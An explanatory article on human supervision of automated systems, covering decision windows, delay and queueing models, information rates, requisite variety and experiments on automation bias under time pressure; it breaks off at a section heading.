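# Human-machine decisions when time, understanding or the interface falls short

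## The decision loop and three ways it falls short

Human-machine decision making divides decisions between people and automated equipment, such as a pilot and an autopilot, a plant operator and a control computer, or a driver and a car that can steer itself. In most cases the machine senses and acts quickly, while a person sets its goals, watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. This works only if the person has enough time, understands what is happening and can see the information that matters.

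If a driver travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) sees an obstacle 60 metres ahead, they have two seconds to react. That is enough time to brake or swerve by reflex, but not to work out what the object is and which way round it is safe. Braking alone would only slow the car a little before it hit the obstacle. The Texas Department of Transportation's design manual, TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, assumes that cars slow by 3.4 metres per second every second, and at that rate this car needs about 130 metres to stop once the brakes are on.

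### Time needed and time available

The cycle in which a person takes in information, understands it and responds is the *comprehension loop*. Traffic researchers time it in four stages, which the National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for road safety staff, lists as detection, identification, decision and response. The clock usually starts when an object enters the driver's field of view and stops when the hand or foot begins to move. The *decision window* is the time from when someone could first detect a problem to the last moment at which action can still change the outcome. A considered human response is possible only if

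time to detect + identify + decide + begin to respond ≤ decision window.

The window depends on the action. To stop short of an obstacle at distance *D*, a driver at speed *v* who can slow at rate *a* must brake within (*D* − *v*²/2*a*)/*v* seconds. At 200 metres, the window is about 2.3 seconds. At 60 metres the result is negative, so the window for stopping had closed before the driver could see anything, though the driver could still swerve.

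The time needed also varies, mostly because some situations take longer to understand. Texas designers allow 2.5 seconds before braking for an ordinary stop. Where the hazard is unexpected or hard to recognise, they allow 3.0 seconds on a rural road and 9.1 on an urban one, and up to 14.5 seconds for a complete change of speed, path or direction on an urban road. At 65 miles per hour, an ordinary stop requires 645 feet of visible road, and a stop in cluttered urban surroundings requires 1,275. The car brakes equally well in both cases, so the extra 630 feet (about 190 metres) gives the driver time to understand the scene.

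These allowances are deliberately generous. The Federal Highway Administration puts normal reaction times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds and notes that the 2.5-second figure covers more than 90 per cent of drivers. Reaction time may also not be a fixed human quantity. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) argues that drivers in real emergencies respond fairly fast to the growing image of the vehicle ahead, a cue that builds up late, rather than slowly to a "hazard onset" defined by a researcher. If so, some drivers seem slow only because the cue came late.

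### Three conditions

In the example of the obstacle at 60 metres, the driver has less time than the decision loop takes. The driver may understand cars and obstacles perfectly well and still not have time to use that knowledge.

In other cases nobody present understands the situation well enough, and extra time may not help. Grisogono (2020), in *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, reviews a long research programme in which people tried to manage simulated worlds with many interacting parts. Most had early successes, but their actions had side effects, their attempts to fix these caused further problems, and about 90 per cent drove their worlds into chronic or catastrophic failure. According to Grisogono, such problems are hard because the parts depend on one another and can't be solved one at a time, because feedback makes straight-line forecasts wrong, and because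 important causes stay hidden, so that several explanations fit the same evidence. The minority who succeeded built a model of causes, tolerated ambiguity and kept questioning their own view. Grisogono concedes that research of this kind is sparse, and simulated worlds differ from control rooms, but the result is evidence against assuming that people will generally think well enough if they have time.

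The remaining condition is a faulty interface. The displays and controls through which a person sees and steers the machine may delay information, hide it or deliver too much. A National Academies committee on joint human-computer decisions observed in 2014 that sensors measure what they can, which is seldom what the decision maker most needs to know. An example of too much information is the *alarm flood*, a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can handle them.

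Each condition makes the others worse. The National Academies handbook shows a motorway interchange where the first overhead signs suggest that the city centre and Seattle lie in the same direction. Some 600 feet later, the next signs omit the city centre. An overpass hides the split until the driver is nearly on it, and the driver then has roughly a second to read four more signs, which are inconsistent with the earlier ones. At walking pace this would be a nuisance, but at speed the confusing signs take up time the driver needs, and the lack of time means they do more harm than good.

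A display can also shorten the time available to act by hiding the start of a failure. In *Ironies of Automation*, a psychologist's critique of automation in process plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) points out that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for its effects, so the readings stay normal until the trend is beyond control. An operator who might have had an hour to act gets only the last few minutes, when the state of the plant is harder to interpret. Poor understanding lengthens the decision loop. An operator who does not know which of a hundred readings matters has to look through all of them, so a display that serves an expert well overwhelms someone facing an unfamiliar fault. Adding readings to explain the fault may make this worse, because the operator has to read those too.

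### Human and machine time scales

A person waiting for a light to come on can press a button in about a quarter of a second, but recognising something takes longer. According to MIT's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, people who got a single glance at a road scene needed 390 to 600 milliseconds to detect and react to a hazard, and younger drivers were nearly twice as fast as older ones. Physically avoiding the hazard takes about 1.5 seconds, even for people already driving with their eyes on the road. In MIT CSAIL's posting of the same announcement, the researcher Wolfe adds that a driverless car would need a couple of hundred milliseconds just to alert its driver. Such an alert is a *takeover request*, a signal from an automated system that a person must resume control. The driver may have to look up from a phone before responding to it.

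Diagnosis has a different timescale. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has not had that time, and must act on very little information if quick action is needed.

| Time scale | What a person can do | What a machine or process can do |
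|---|---|---|
| Microseconds | Nothing | A trading computer receives a price and sends an order |
| Hundredths of a second | Nothing | An airbag controller detects a crash and fires the airbag |
| 0.25 to 0.6 seconds | Press a button at an expected light; spot a hazard in one glance | A driverless car issues an alert, which takes about 0.2 seconds |
| 0.75 to 2.5 seconds | Begin braking for a plain hazard | A car at 30 metres per second covers 22 to 75 metres |
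| 3 to 15 seconds | Read a confusing road and choose a path | The fastest faults in a nuclear reactor develop |
| Minutes to hours | Build up a picture of a plant; diagnose an unfamiliar fault | A chemical process drifts off course; a software agent works through a long task |

A single job can span most of this range. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) divides driving into nested control loops: steering and pedal work over milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and navigation over minutes to hours. So a person who is too slow for one level of a task may be fast enough for the level above it.

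### Where the person stands

Much automation relies on *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and watches while a machine does the moment-to-moment control. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in this arrangement. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, and then ask a person to check that it is deciding correctly. The supervisor cannot make that check in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Supervisors may also develop *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. Those who must approve a stream of routine requests are prone to *approval fatigue*, a loss of attention to what they are approving.

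Three phrases describe how much say a person keeps in a machine's actions. Someone *in the loop* must approve each action, someone *on the loop* watches and can intervene, and someone *out of the loop* cannot approve or intervene in time. Usage varies between fields, which matters when comparing evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that in US weapons policy, a weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that a person has selected, a category that includes "fire and forget" weapons. The *Defense Primer* (2024) adds that operators of on-the-loop weapons can monitor and halt an engagement, while out-of-the-loop weapons need no further human intervention once activated. For Merat and colleagues, a driver is in the loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the road, and on the loop when monitoring without controlling. By their definition,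 a driver who has both hands on the wheel but is not paying attention to the road is out of the loop, even though no machine has taken over any of the driving.

Giving someone the title of supervisor therefore does little to show that they control the machine. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report on armed robots treated some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop because their supervision was so limited. The test is whether the supervisor's comprehension loop fits inside the decision window. Where it does not, people have to decide beforehand. They can define an *action envelope*, a limited set of actions that an accountable person has authorised a machine to take without asking. They can also set a *circuit breaker*, a rule fixed in advance that halts a process when a measured limit is passed. Both work best when the system has a *safe state*, a condition it can enter and hold without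 harm while people work out what is wrong. Shutting down does not always provide one, as Bainbridge notes of aircraft in flight.

To step in usefully, the supervisor needs *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Merat and colleagues take this from a 1995 definition by the engineer Mica Endsley. By this definition, looking at a screen is not enough, just as a driver may see brake lights without grasping that the traffic ahead is about to stop.

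Military writers describe the same process as the *observe-orient-decide-act cycle*, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed from studies of fighter combat. Blaha describes the stages in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*. A person observes by gathering information from the senses, instruments and events, then orients by fitting that information together with experience, culture and an existing picture of the world. The person then decides on a course, or goes back for more information, and acts, which changes the situation and supplies new things to observe. Boyd considered orientation the most important stage because it shapes all the others. People often read the cycle as advice to complete it faster than the opponent, but Blaha thinks human speed limits leave little to gain that way and that predicting the other party's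 decisions offers more. Critics object that the model describes decision-making without explaining it and leaves out delay, which later versions added. The model is modestly useful here because it separates observing and acting, which a machine can speed up a great deal, from the person's orientation, which still takes as long as before.

### Wiener and Licklider in 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people may lose effective control of fast machines because they act too slowly. A car, for example, may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it. People's understanding could lag even further behind. Wiener gave the example of a draughts program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it. People might eventually understand such a machine, but too late for their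 criticism to matter.

Wiener also saw that controlling a machine takes more than an off switch. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. An operator who can stop a machine but lacks the information to know when is in much the same state. Wiener wanted human understanding to develop in step with machine performance, but did not say how to achieve this. His more practical advice was that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably to interrupt, we should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. The essay argues from analogy and presents no measurements, but its account of the problem has needed little correction.

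Two months earlier, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had published a more hopeful view. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership in which people set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results while computers do the routine work in between. One aim was to make computers useful for thinking that has to be done quickly. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over. Calculating the answer took 47 seconds, and nearly all the remaining time went to getting the problem into the computer and the answer out. Licklider therefore judged displays and controls the least advanced part of computing, and cautioned that a military commander should not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision.

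Licklider's evidence for the partnership was a log of his own working hours, in which about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, calculating and plotting graphs. A machine that takes over these chores shortens the human decision loop considerably. It helps much less in Wiener's case, where the machine acts too fast for the person to keep up. Licklider also left people to handle the very improbable situations. Bainbridge later found that automation makes this job harder, because operators who seldom control a process lose the skill to rescue it.

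Several kinds of evidence can help establish how often these problems occur and what reduces them. Mathematical models of delay and workload can show that a loop cannot keep up, provided their assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually with volunteers who know the danger isn't real. Accident investigators reconstruct real events in great detail but see mainly the ones that went wrong. Operating records also cover uneventful days, but they seldom show what the operator believed. An effect found in both the laboratory and the field deserves more confidence than either result alone. Where the two disagree, the differences between volunteers and working operators are a good place to start looking for the reason.

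## What models of delay, workload and complexity predict

Comparing a person's comprehension loop with the decision window covers only a single decision. Most supervisors correct the same deviation repeatedly, work through a stream of cases, or oversee a system that can go wrong in more ways than they have controls for. Five models extend the comparison to such work, drawn from control engineering, psychology, operations research, information theory and cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things). They are simple enough to work by hand because they leave out much of what people do.

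### Correcting an error that is already out of date

Suppose a remote operator steers a vehicle along a line while watching a delayed picture. If *x*(*t*) is the vehicle's distance from the line at time *t*, the simplest model of the steering is

*x*′(*t*) = −*K* *x*(*t* − *d*).

The vehicle moves back towards the line at a speed proportional to the error as it stood *d* seconds ago. The delay *d* runs from a change in the vehicle's position to the moment the correction takes effect, so it includes the operator's comprehension loop as well as any lag in the equipment. *K* is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, a larger *K* always brings the vehicle back sooner. With one, the error dies away only if

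*K* × *d* < π/2 (about 1.57).

At exactly π/2, the vehicle swings from side to side forever, and each full swing takes four times the delay. The operator therefore sees where the vehicle was a quarter of a swing earlier. When the vehicle crosses the line, the picture still shows it at its farthest point, so the operator commands the fastest movement. Above π/2, each swing is wider than the last.

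A delay of 0.5 seconds allows any *K* up to about 3.1 per second, and a delay of 5 seconds allows only 0.31. Suppose an operator corrects at *K* = 0.5, starting with the vehicle 1 metre off the line. With the half-second delay, the error fades smoothly. With the 5-second delay, each correction is reasonable given the picture on the screen, but that picture is five seconds old. The operator sees a 1-metre error for the first five seconds and keeps correcting it, which puts the vehicle 1.5 metres off on the other side. The vehicle reaches 2 metres before turning back, then swings about 3.6 metres past the line on the side where it started.

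An operator with a long delay therefore has to correct gently. To avoid overshooting at all, the operator must keep *K* × *d* at or below about 0.37. With the 5-second delay, *K* can be at most about 0.07, and removing nine-tenths of the error takes about 20 seconds. An operator with a half-second delay can correct ten times as strongly and remove the same share in 2 seconds.

Gentle correction fails if the deviation grows by itself, as a toppling pole or an overheating reaction does. Adding growth at a rate *a* changes the equation to *x*′(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *K* *x*(*t* − *d*). If *a* × *d* is 1 or more, no value of *K* will bring the deviation back to zero. An operator with a 5-second delay therefore cannot control a deviation that would double on its own in less than about 3.5 seconds, whatever correction strength they choose.

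People and animals partly escape these limits by predicting. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits on the performance* simulated animals of different sizes recovering their posture after a push. Correction by feedback took about 7.7 times the delay in nerves and muscles. Movements planned in advance were faster at every size, 3.8 times as fast in the smaller animals and 1.3 times as fast in the largest. For a 70-kilogram animal, the paper's formulas give roughly 0.6 seconds with feedback and 0.3 seconds with a planned movement. *Mechanical control*, a review of how animals control movement, also concludes that nerve delays limit how quickly a body can steady itself by feedback alone.

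The equation also assumes that the operator corrects continuously, but drivers do not. According to *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path*, people following a curve correct in separate bursts and sample the scene in between to judge whether they need to correct again. A driver who waits to see the effect of each correction before making the next can stay stable where the equation predicts growing swings. The π/2 limit fits best when someone reacts to the current reading without allowing for corrections that have not yet taken effect. This is easiest to do in an unfamiliar system.

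### Deciding on less evidence

A deadline can change what a person decides as well as when. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick choices between two answers, a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold on one side or the other. The total drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate *v*, noise of size *s* pushes it about, and the thresholds lie at a distance *a* on either side of the starting point. Then

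error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Set *v* and *s* to 1 and measure time in seconds. A threshold of 1.5 gives a mean decision time of 1.4 seconds and an error rate of about 5 per cent. A person who halves the threshold to meet a deadline decides in half a second and is wrong 18 per cent of the time. Doubling the threshold instead, to 3, takes 3 seconds and nearly eliminates errors, so extra time is worth most to the people who have least of it.

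The quality of the evidence matters even more. If a cluttered display halves the drift rate, the person needs four times as long, about 5.4 seconds, to get back to 5 per cent errors. The model represents a situation that nobody present understands as zero drift, meaning that the evidence favours neither answer. A person who waits ten times as long will then still be right only half the time.

The model treats machine advice as a head start towards the answer the machine recommends. Suppose wrong advice moves the starting point by 0.5. With the threshold at 1.5, the person follows it to the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time. If hurrying lowers the threshold to 0.75, the head start covers two-thirds of the distance and the person goes wrong 59 per cent of the time. When the advice is right, the same change raises errors only from under 2 per cent to just over 3. The model thus predicts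 that time pressure does most of its harm when the machine is wrong. Experimenters have tested this by giving people advice under time pressure.

Laboratory work supports the general idea of a threshold but complicates the timing. In *The Silent Period of Evidence Integration in Fast Decision Making*, Rüter, Sprekeler and colleagues (2013) had three observers judge whether the lower of two short vertical lines lay to the left or right of the upper one. The observers had 600 milliseconds to respond after a signal, but the lines appeared 50 to 230 milliseconds after that signal, so they sometimes answered having seen almost nothing. Answers given in the first 250 to 300 milliseconds after the lines appeared were no better than guesses. Accuracy then rose to 75 per cent within another 63 milliseconds on average.

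If evidence fed straight into a race towards a threshold, the decision would take roughly those 63 milliseconds. Rüter and colleagues tested this by showing one pair of lines for 80 milliseconds and then replacing it with a pair offset the other way. The first pair should have decided the answer before the second appeared, but the second dominated the answers of all three observers. They propose that evidence first collects in a leaky store, where newer evidence displaces older, and only then drives the race. The study tested only three observers on one kind of figure, and Rüter and colleagues concede that two conflicting figures may set off processes that a single figure does not. Still, the results suggest that part of what looks like sensory delay is decision time, and that a deadline short enough to cut into that time produces guesses.

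The model fits a sentry's decision about whether a shape is a person better than it fits an engineer's diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault. The sentry knows the two possible answers in advance, but the engineer has to think of the possible answers and choose which reading to look at next. The engineer's evidence also arrives in separate chunks.

### One reviewer and many cases

A person may have ample time for each case and still fall behind. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and handling times that vary at random around an average. If the reviewer can handle *μ* cases an hour and *λ* arrive, the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is

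*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

For a reviewer who handles 60 cases an hour, 40 arrivals an hour give a mean delay of 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes. At 57 arrivals, the mean delay is 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The workload rises by about two-fifths and the delay grows almost sevenfold, even though the reviewer still has 5 per cent of the hour free. The reviewer can't use idle minutes from a quiet spell to handle cases that later arrive together. The model also gives the share of cases that take longer than any given time, which is the relevant figure when each case has a decision window. The last column below assumes a window of five minutes.

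| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time per case | Cases that miss a 5-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 3 minutes | 19% |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 43% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 78% |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 92% |

Much of this delay comes from variation in when cases arrive and how long they take. If every case took exactly one minute and only the arrivals were random, the mean time at 57 cases an hour would fall from 20 minutes to 10.5. If the arrivals were also evenly spaced, no case would wait and the mean would be one minute.

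Reducing the caseload from 57 to 40 an hour by filtering cuts the mean delay from 20 minutes to 3 only if the remaining cases are no harder on average than before. Suppose a machine takes over the 17 easiest cases, which took the reviewer a few seconds each, and the other 40 take 1.4 minutes on average. The reviewer can now handle only about 43 an hour, and the mean delay is 21 minutes, slightly longer than before.

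Real queues can be worse or better than the model predicts. The formula gives a long-run average, but an alarm flood is a burst. If a fault sets off 100 alarms in ten minutes and an operator can deal with one a minute, 90 are still waiting when the burst ends, and the last of them waits an hour and a half. On the other hand, one diagnosis may resolve fifty alarms that share a cause, and a sensible operator deals with the urgent ones first. People also speed up when they see a backlog. If they do this by checking less, the queue shortens but they make more errors, as the drift-diffusion model predicts when a person lowers the decision threshold.

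Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a related formula in 2003 for the number of robots one person can supervise. They called this number the *fan-out*:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a machine can safely run unattended, and interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before it can run unattended again. If neglect time is 4 minutes and interaction time is 1 minute, one person can look after 5 machines by visiting each in turn.

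That schedule fills every minute of the supervisor's time and works only if the machines need attention in strict rotation. If the periods vary at random around the same averages, a machine in a group of five waits about 1.2 minutes for attention after its safe period runs out, compared with about half a minute in a group of three. The formula also omits the time a person needs to recall what each machine was doing. If that adds 30 seconds to every visit, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.7, which in practice means three. The formula fails altogether when the machines need help at once, for instance because of fog or a shared software fault. Fan-out is therefore best treated as an upper limit, and the logs of people who supervise fleets of vehicles and software agents contain cases of supervisors working beyond it.

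### Ten bits per second

Queueing models take a person's handling rate as given. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the rate for human behaviour in general at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so ten bits can pick out one possibility in 1,024. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained the figure with the example of a typist, who might type any of about 1,000 different strings in the next second.

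An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Consistent with this estimate, typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so pressing a key slightly harder adds no information.

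Zheng and Meister got similar results from feats that involve little movement. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting it. The cube has some 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion took in about 12 bits per second. A record holder who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits per second, and another who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in 5. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister say that people can pursue only one line of thought at a time, so even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another. They also argue that the feeling of seeing a whole scene in detail is an illusion, since sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point of gaze. An operator who has read only two dials may similarly feel that they have taken in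 the whole control panel.

Ten bits per second is a rounded figure for a wide range of rates. Those in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses to signals up to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising an object. The estimate also depends on which units are counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a comparison of animal communication with speech, cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second when counting sounds and about 13 when counting words.

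Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, accepted the figure for conscious tasks but told The New York Times (2024) that the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a far higher rate. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, calculated that describing fourteen groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. However, that calculation treats the position of each group of joints as independent of the other groups and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier, so the true figure must be a good deal lower. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who is thanked in the paper's acknowledgments, told Scientific American that the paper seems to identify a basic speed limit on conscious thought.

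The conscious figure is the relevant one for supervision, but existing estimates assume a natural body and a fixed interface, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) observes. The paper defines the rate as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove per second. A bad interface can cut this rate much further. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets achieved about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with a brain-computer interface.

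If a panel has 100 unrelated dials, each equally likely to show any of ten values, it holds 332 bits. At 10 bits per second, a person would need at least 33 seconds to take it in. If each dial is normal 99 per cent of the time, the panel holds only about 11 bits, which would take roughly one second. These times are minimums, since nobody can look at a hundred dials in a second. But the calculation explains why a panel that an operator reads easily on an ordinary day becomes unreadable during a strange fault, when the readings stop being predictable. The rate of 10 bits per second comes largely from skilled people doing practised tasks with a known right answer, so a puzzled operator is probably slower.

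### Help that takes more effort

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt prove in *Human and Machine* that a machine that supplies accurate information does not always save people's limited attention. Their model comes from *rational inattention*, a branch of economics in which people decide how closely to look at something by weighing the benefit of being right against the mental effort.

Imagine an inspector who must label components sound or faulty, and who knows that 20 per cent are faulty. A correct label is worth 1 point. Attention costs *c* points for each natural unit of information (about 1.44 bits) that the inspector extracts. It is worth examining a component only if the inspector's initial belief that it is faulty lies between

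1/(e^(1/*c*) + 1) and e^(1/*c*)/(e^(1/*c*) + 1).

Outside that range, the inspector does better to choose the more likely label without examining the component. Inside it, the inspector examines the component just closely enough to be right with a probability equal to the upper limit.

With *c* = 1 the range runs from 27 to 73 per cent. A 20 per cent belief that a component is faulty falls below it, so the inspector passes everything without looking and is right 80 per cent of the time. If a machine test that takes no effort to use clears 60 per cent of the components, and never clears a faulty one, half of the remaining 40 per cent are faulty. A belief of 50 per cent is inside the range, so the inspector examines these and gets 73 per cent of them right. Overall accuracy rises from 80 to 89 per cent, and the share of components that are faulty but passed falls from 20 per cent to about 5.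 But the inspector now has to make some effort, and wrongly rejects about 5 per cent of all components, up from none.

*Human and Machine* shows that, under its assumptions, machine input always improves overall accuracy but can increase one kind of error and a person's effort. The extra effort appears when close attention is difficult. At *c* = 0.5, the same inspector would already have been examining components without help, and the machine would save a little effort. In a working-paper version, Boyacı and colleagues equate this difficulty with time pressure and multitasking, which are among the main reasons for installing such an aid.

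In this example, the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra effort. That gain depends on strong assumptions, though. The machine's information may be incomplete but is never wrong, and the inspector knows exactly what it means and adjusts their belief correctly. These assumptions rule out automation bias and approval fatigue. The model is most useful as a warning that an aid may increase a person's workload even when the machine and the person both perform perfectly.

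### Matching responses to disturbances

The remaining model concerns complexity, and time does not enter into it. The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a controller can hold a system steady only if it has enough different responses for the different things that can disturb the system. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities *variety*, and his result is known as the *law of requisite variety*. In its simplest form,

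number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, at least 8 different outcomes remain, however well the controller chooses. The controller must use at least one response for 8 or more disturbances. Ashby assumes that different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes, so those disturbances produce at least 8 outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, the controller would need 64 responses.

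A designer can lower the minimum number of outcomes by adding responses or by reducing disturbances. Doubling the responses to 16 lowers the minimum to 4. Cutting the disturbances from 64 to 16 while keeping the original 8 responses lowers it to 2. Reducing disturbances is often easier for the operator, because adding responses means the operator has to learn them and choose among them in the time available.

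Each added component that can either work or fail doubles the number of combinations of disturbances, so six components give 64 combinations and seven give 128. If a designer separates the six into two groups of three that cannot affect each other, an operator can treat each group alone and has only 8 combinations to learn for each, or 16 in all. Accident investigators have described the opposite in power grids and other tightly coupled systems, where one failure sets off the next before anyone can separate them.

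An interface can keep an operator from using every available response. If an operator has 8 controls but the display sorts all 64 disturbances into 4 kinds of warning, the operator can use at most 4 of them, one for each warning. The minimum number of different outcomes then rises from 8 to 16. Adding controls would not help until the display distinguished more cases.

Ashby's assumption that each response gives a different result for every disturbance is often false. Braking in time prevents a collision whether the obstacle is a dog or a box. Similarly, shutting down to a safe state gives one acceptable outcome for many different faults. The law also counts outcomes regardless of how bad they are, though eight different outcomes may be acceptable if all are harmless. The hardest part of applying the law is listing the possible disturbances. Grisogono's volunteers, who mostly ruined their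 simulated worlds, had no such list, and the side effects of their own actions kept creating new disturbances. People can also invent responses that no designer provided, which is one reason to keep them in a system.

### When the limits combine

The models are more informative together, because an improvement in one part of a process can cause problems in another. The reviewer described earlier receives 57 cases an hour and can handle 60. Suppose an accurate machine aid makes the reviewer think for two seconds longer about each case, which the limited-attention model allows. The reviewer can then handle only about 58 cases an hour, and the mean delay rises from 20 minutes to 56. A trial that measured accuracy one case at a time would miss this added delay and record the aid as a success.

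The reviewer might instead cope by lowering the decision threshold. If the drift-diffusion example is scaled up so that a careful decision takes a minute, halving the threshold cuts the average decision time to about 21 seconds, and the delay falls to around half a minute. Errors rise from about 3 an hour to 10. A manager who monitored only the length of the queue would see a great improvement and miss the additional errors.

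Delay and queueing are also alike in that they cause trouble suddenly. An operator whose *K* × *d* is 1.4 still brings the error under control, but at 1.7 the error grows. A reviewer at two-thirds of capacity seems comfortable, but at 98 per cent each case takes an hour. A long, uneventful record under moderate load is therefore weak evidence of what will happen if delay or demand rises by a fifth. For the same reason, small reductions in load or delay help a great deal near the limit. Urging people to hurry tends to work badly by comparison, because it leads them to correct too strongly or decide on too little evidence.

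These models do not give the numbers for a particular control room. An engineer can measure a camera's lag to the millisecond, but *d* also includes the time a surprised person takes to understand the picture, which varies from one event to the next. The models also cannot determine how people adapt. An overloaded reviewer might rush, postpone the hard cases, ask for help or approve everything, and the equations are equally compatible with all four. Finding out requires observing more than timestamps, because careful and careless approvals look the same in most logs.

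## Experiments on machine advice under time pressure

Experimenters test the drift-diffusion model's predictions about time pressure by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and varying how long they have to decide. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. A person makes a *commission error* by following wrong advice, and an *omission error* by missing a problem the machine failed to flag. Most experiments offer advice on every case, so they provide much better evidence about commission errors.

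People follow wrong advice even when they are in no hurry. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People working alone got 46 per cent right. Those with the chatbot got 71 per cent right on puzzles where it was accurate and 32 per cent where it was not. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. Some would have given the tempting answer anyway, so the fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 12 percentage points. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that the whole series comprised three experiments with more than 1,300 participants. In the later experiments,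 the pattern persisted under time pressure and when people received payment and feedback for accuracy.

### Advice before or after a first answer

A deadline can make people more dependent on advice without lowering their scores. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online volunteers to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. The machine recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The timer turned red when it ran out, but people could take longer. Some people saw the advice from the start, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

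The table shows how results changed when the timer was added. The best medicine scored 100 per cent and the second-best 50. "Poor advice followed" is the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that matched the person's final answer.

| Help given | Score, without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
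| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The rise from 41 to 59 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Scores barely fell because most of the advice was good, and accepting good advice quickly saves time without lowering the score. Part of the rise may have a cause other than automation bias. Someone in a hurry might find the second-best medicine unaided and stop looking, and the measure would count that as following the machine.

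In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute shifts. Time pressure did not clearly increase how often they followed poor advice. Once people had worked against the timer, they kept up the pace after it disappeared. If operators do the same, a busy hour could affect how carefully they check advice in the quiet hour that follows.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found what looks like the opposite result. People followed the machine more when they had longer to reconsider their first answers after seeing its suggestion. The study separated this time from the time people had before giving a first answer, and the effect of that earlier time depended on whether they were solving spatial puzzles or estimating how many objects a picture contained.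 In general, people tended to keep their first answers.

A deadline may make people keep whichever answer they already have, which would explain the results of both studies. That answer is the machine's if the advice comes first, and their own if they have to commit to one before seeing the advice. In a drift-diffusion model, early advice moves the starting point closer to one answer, whereas late advice is further evidence that takes time to absorb. Neither study tested this explanation directly. In Swaroop's study, the group that answered before seeing the advice followed slightly more poor advice with the timer than without it, which is weak evidence against the explanation.

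### Experts against a countdown

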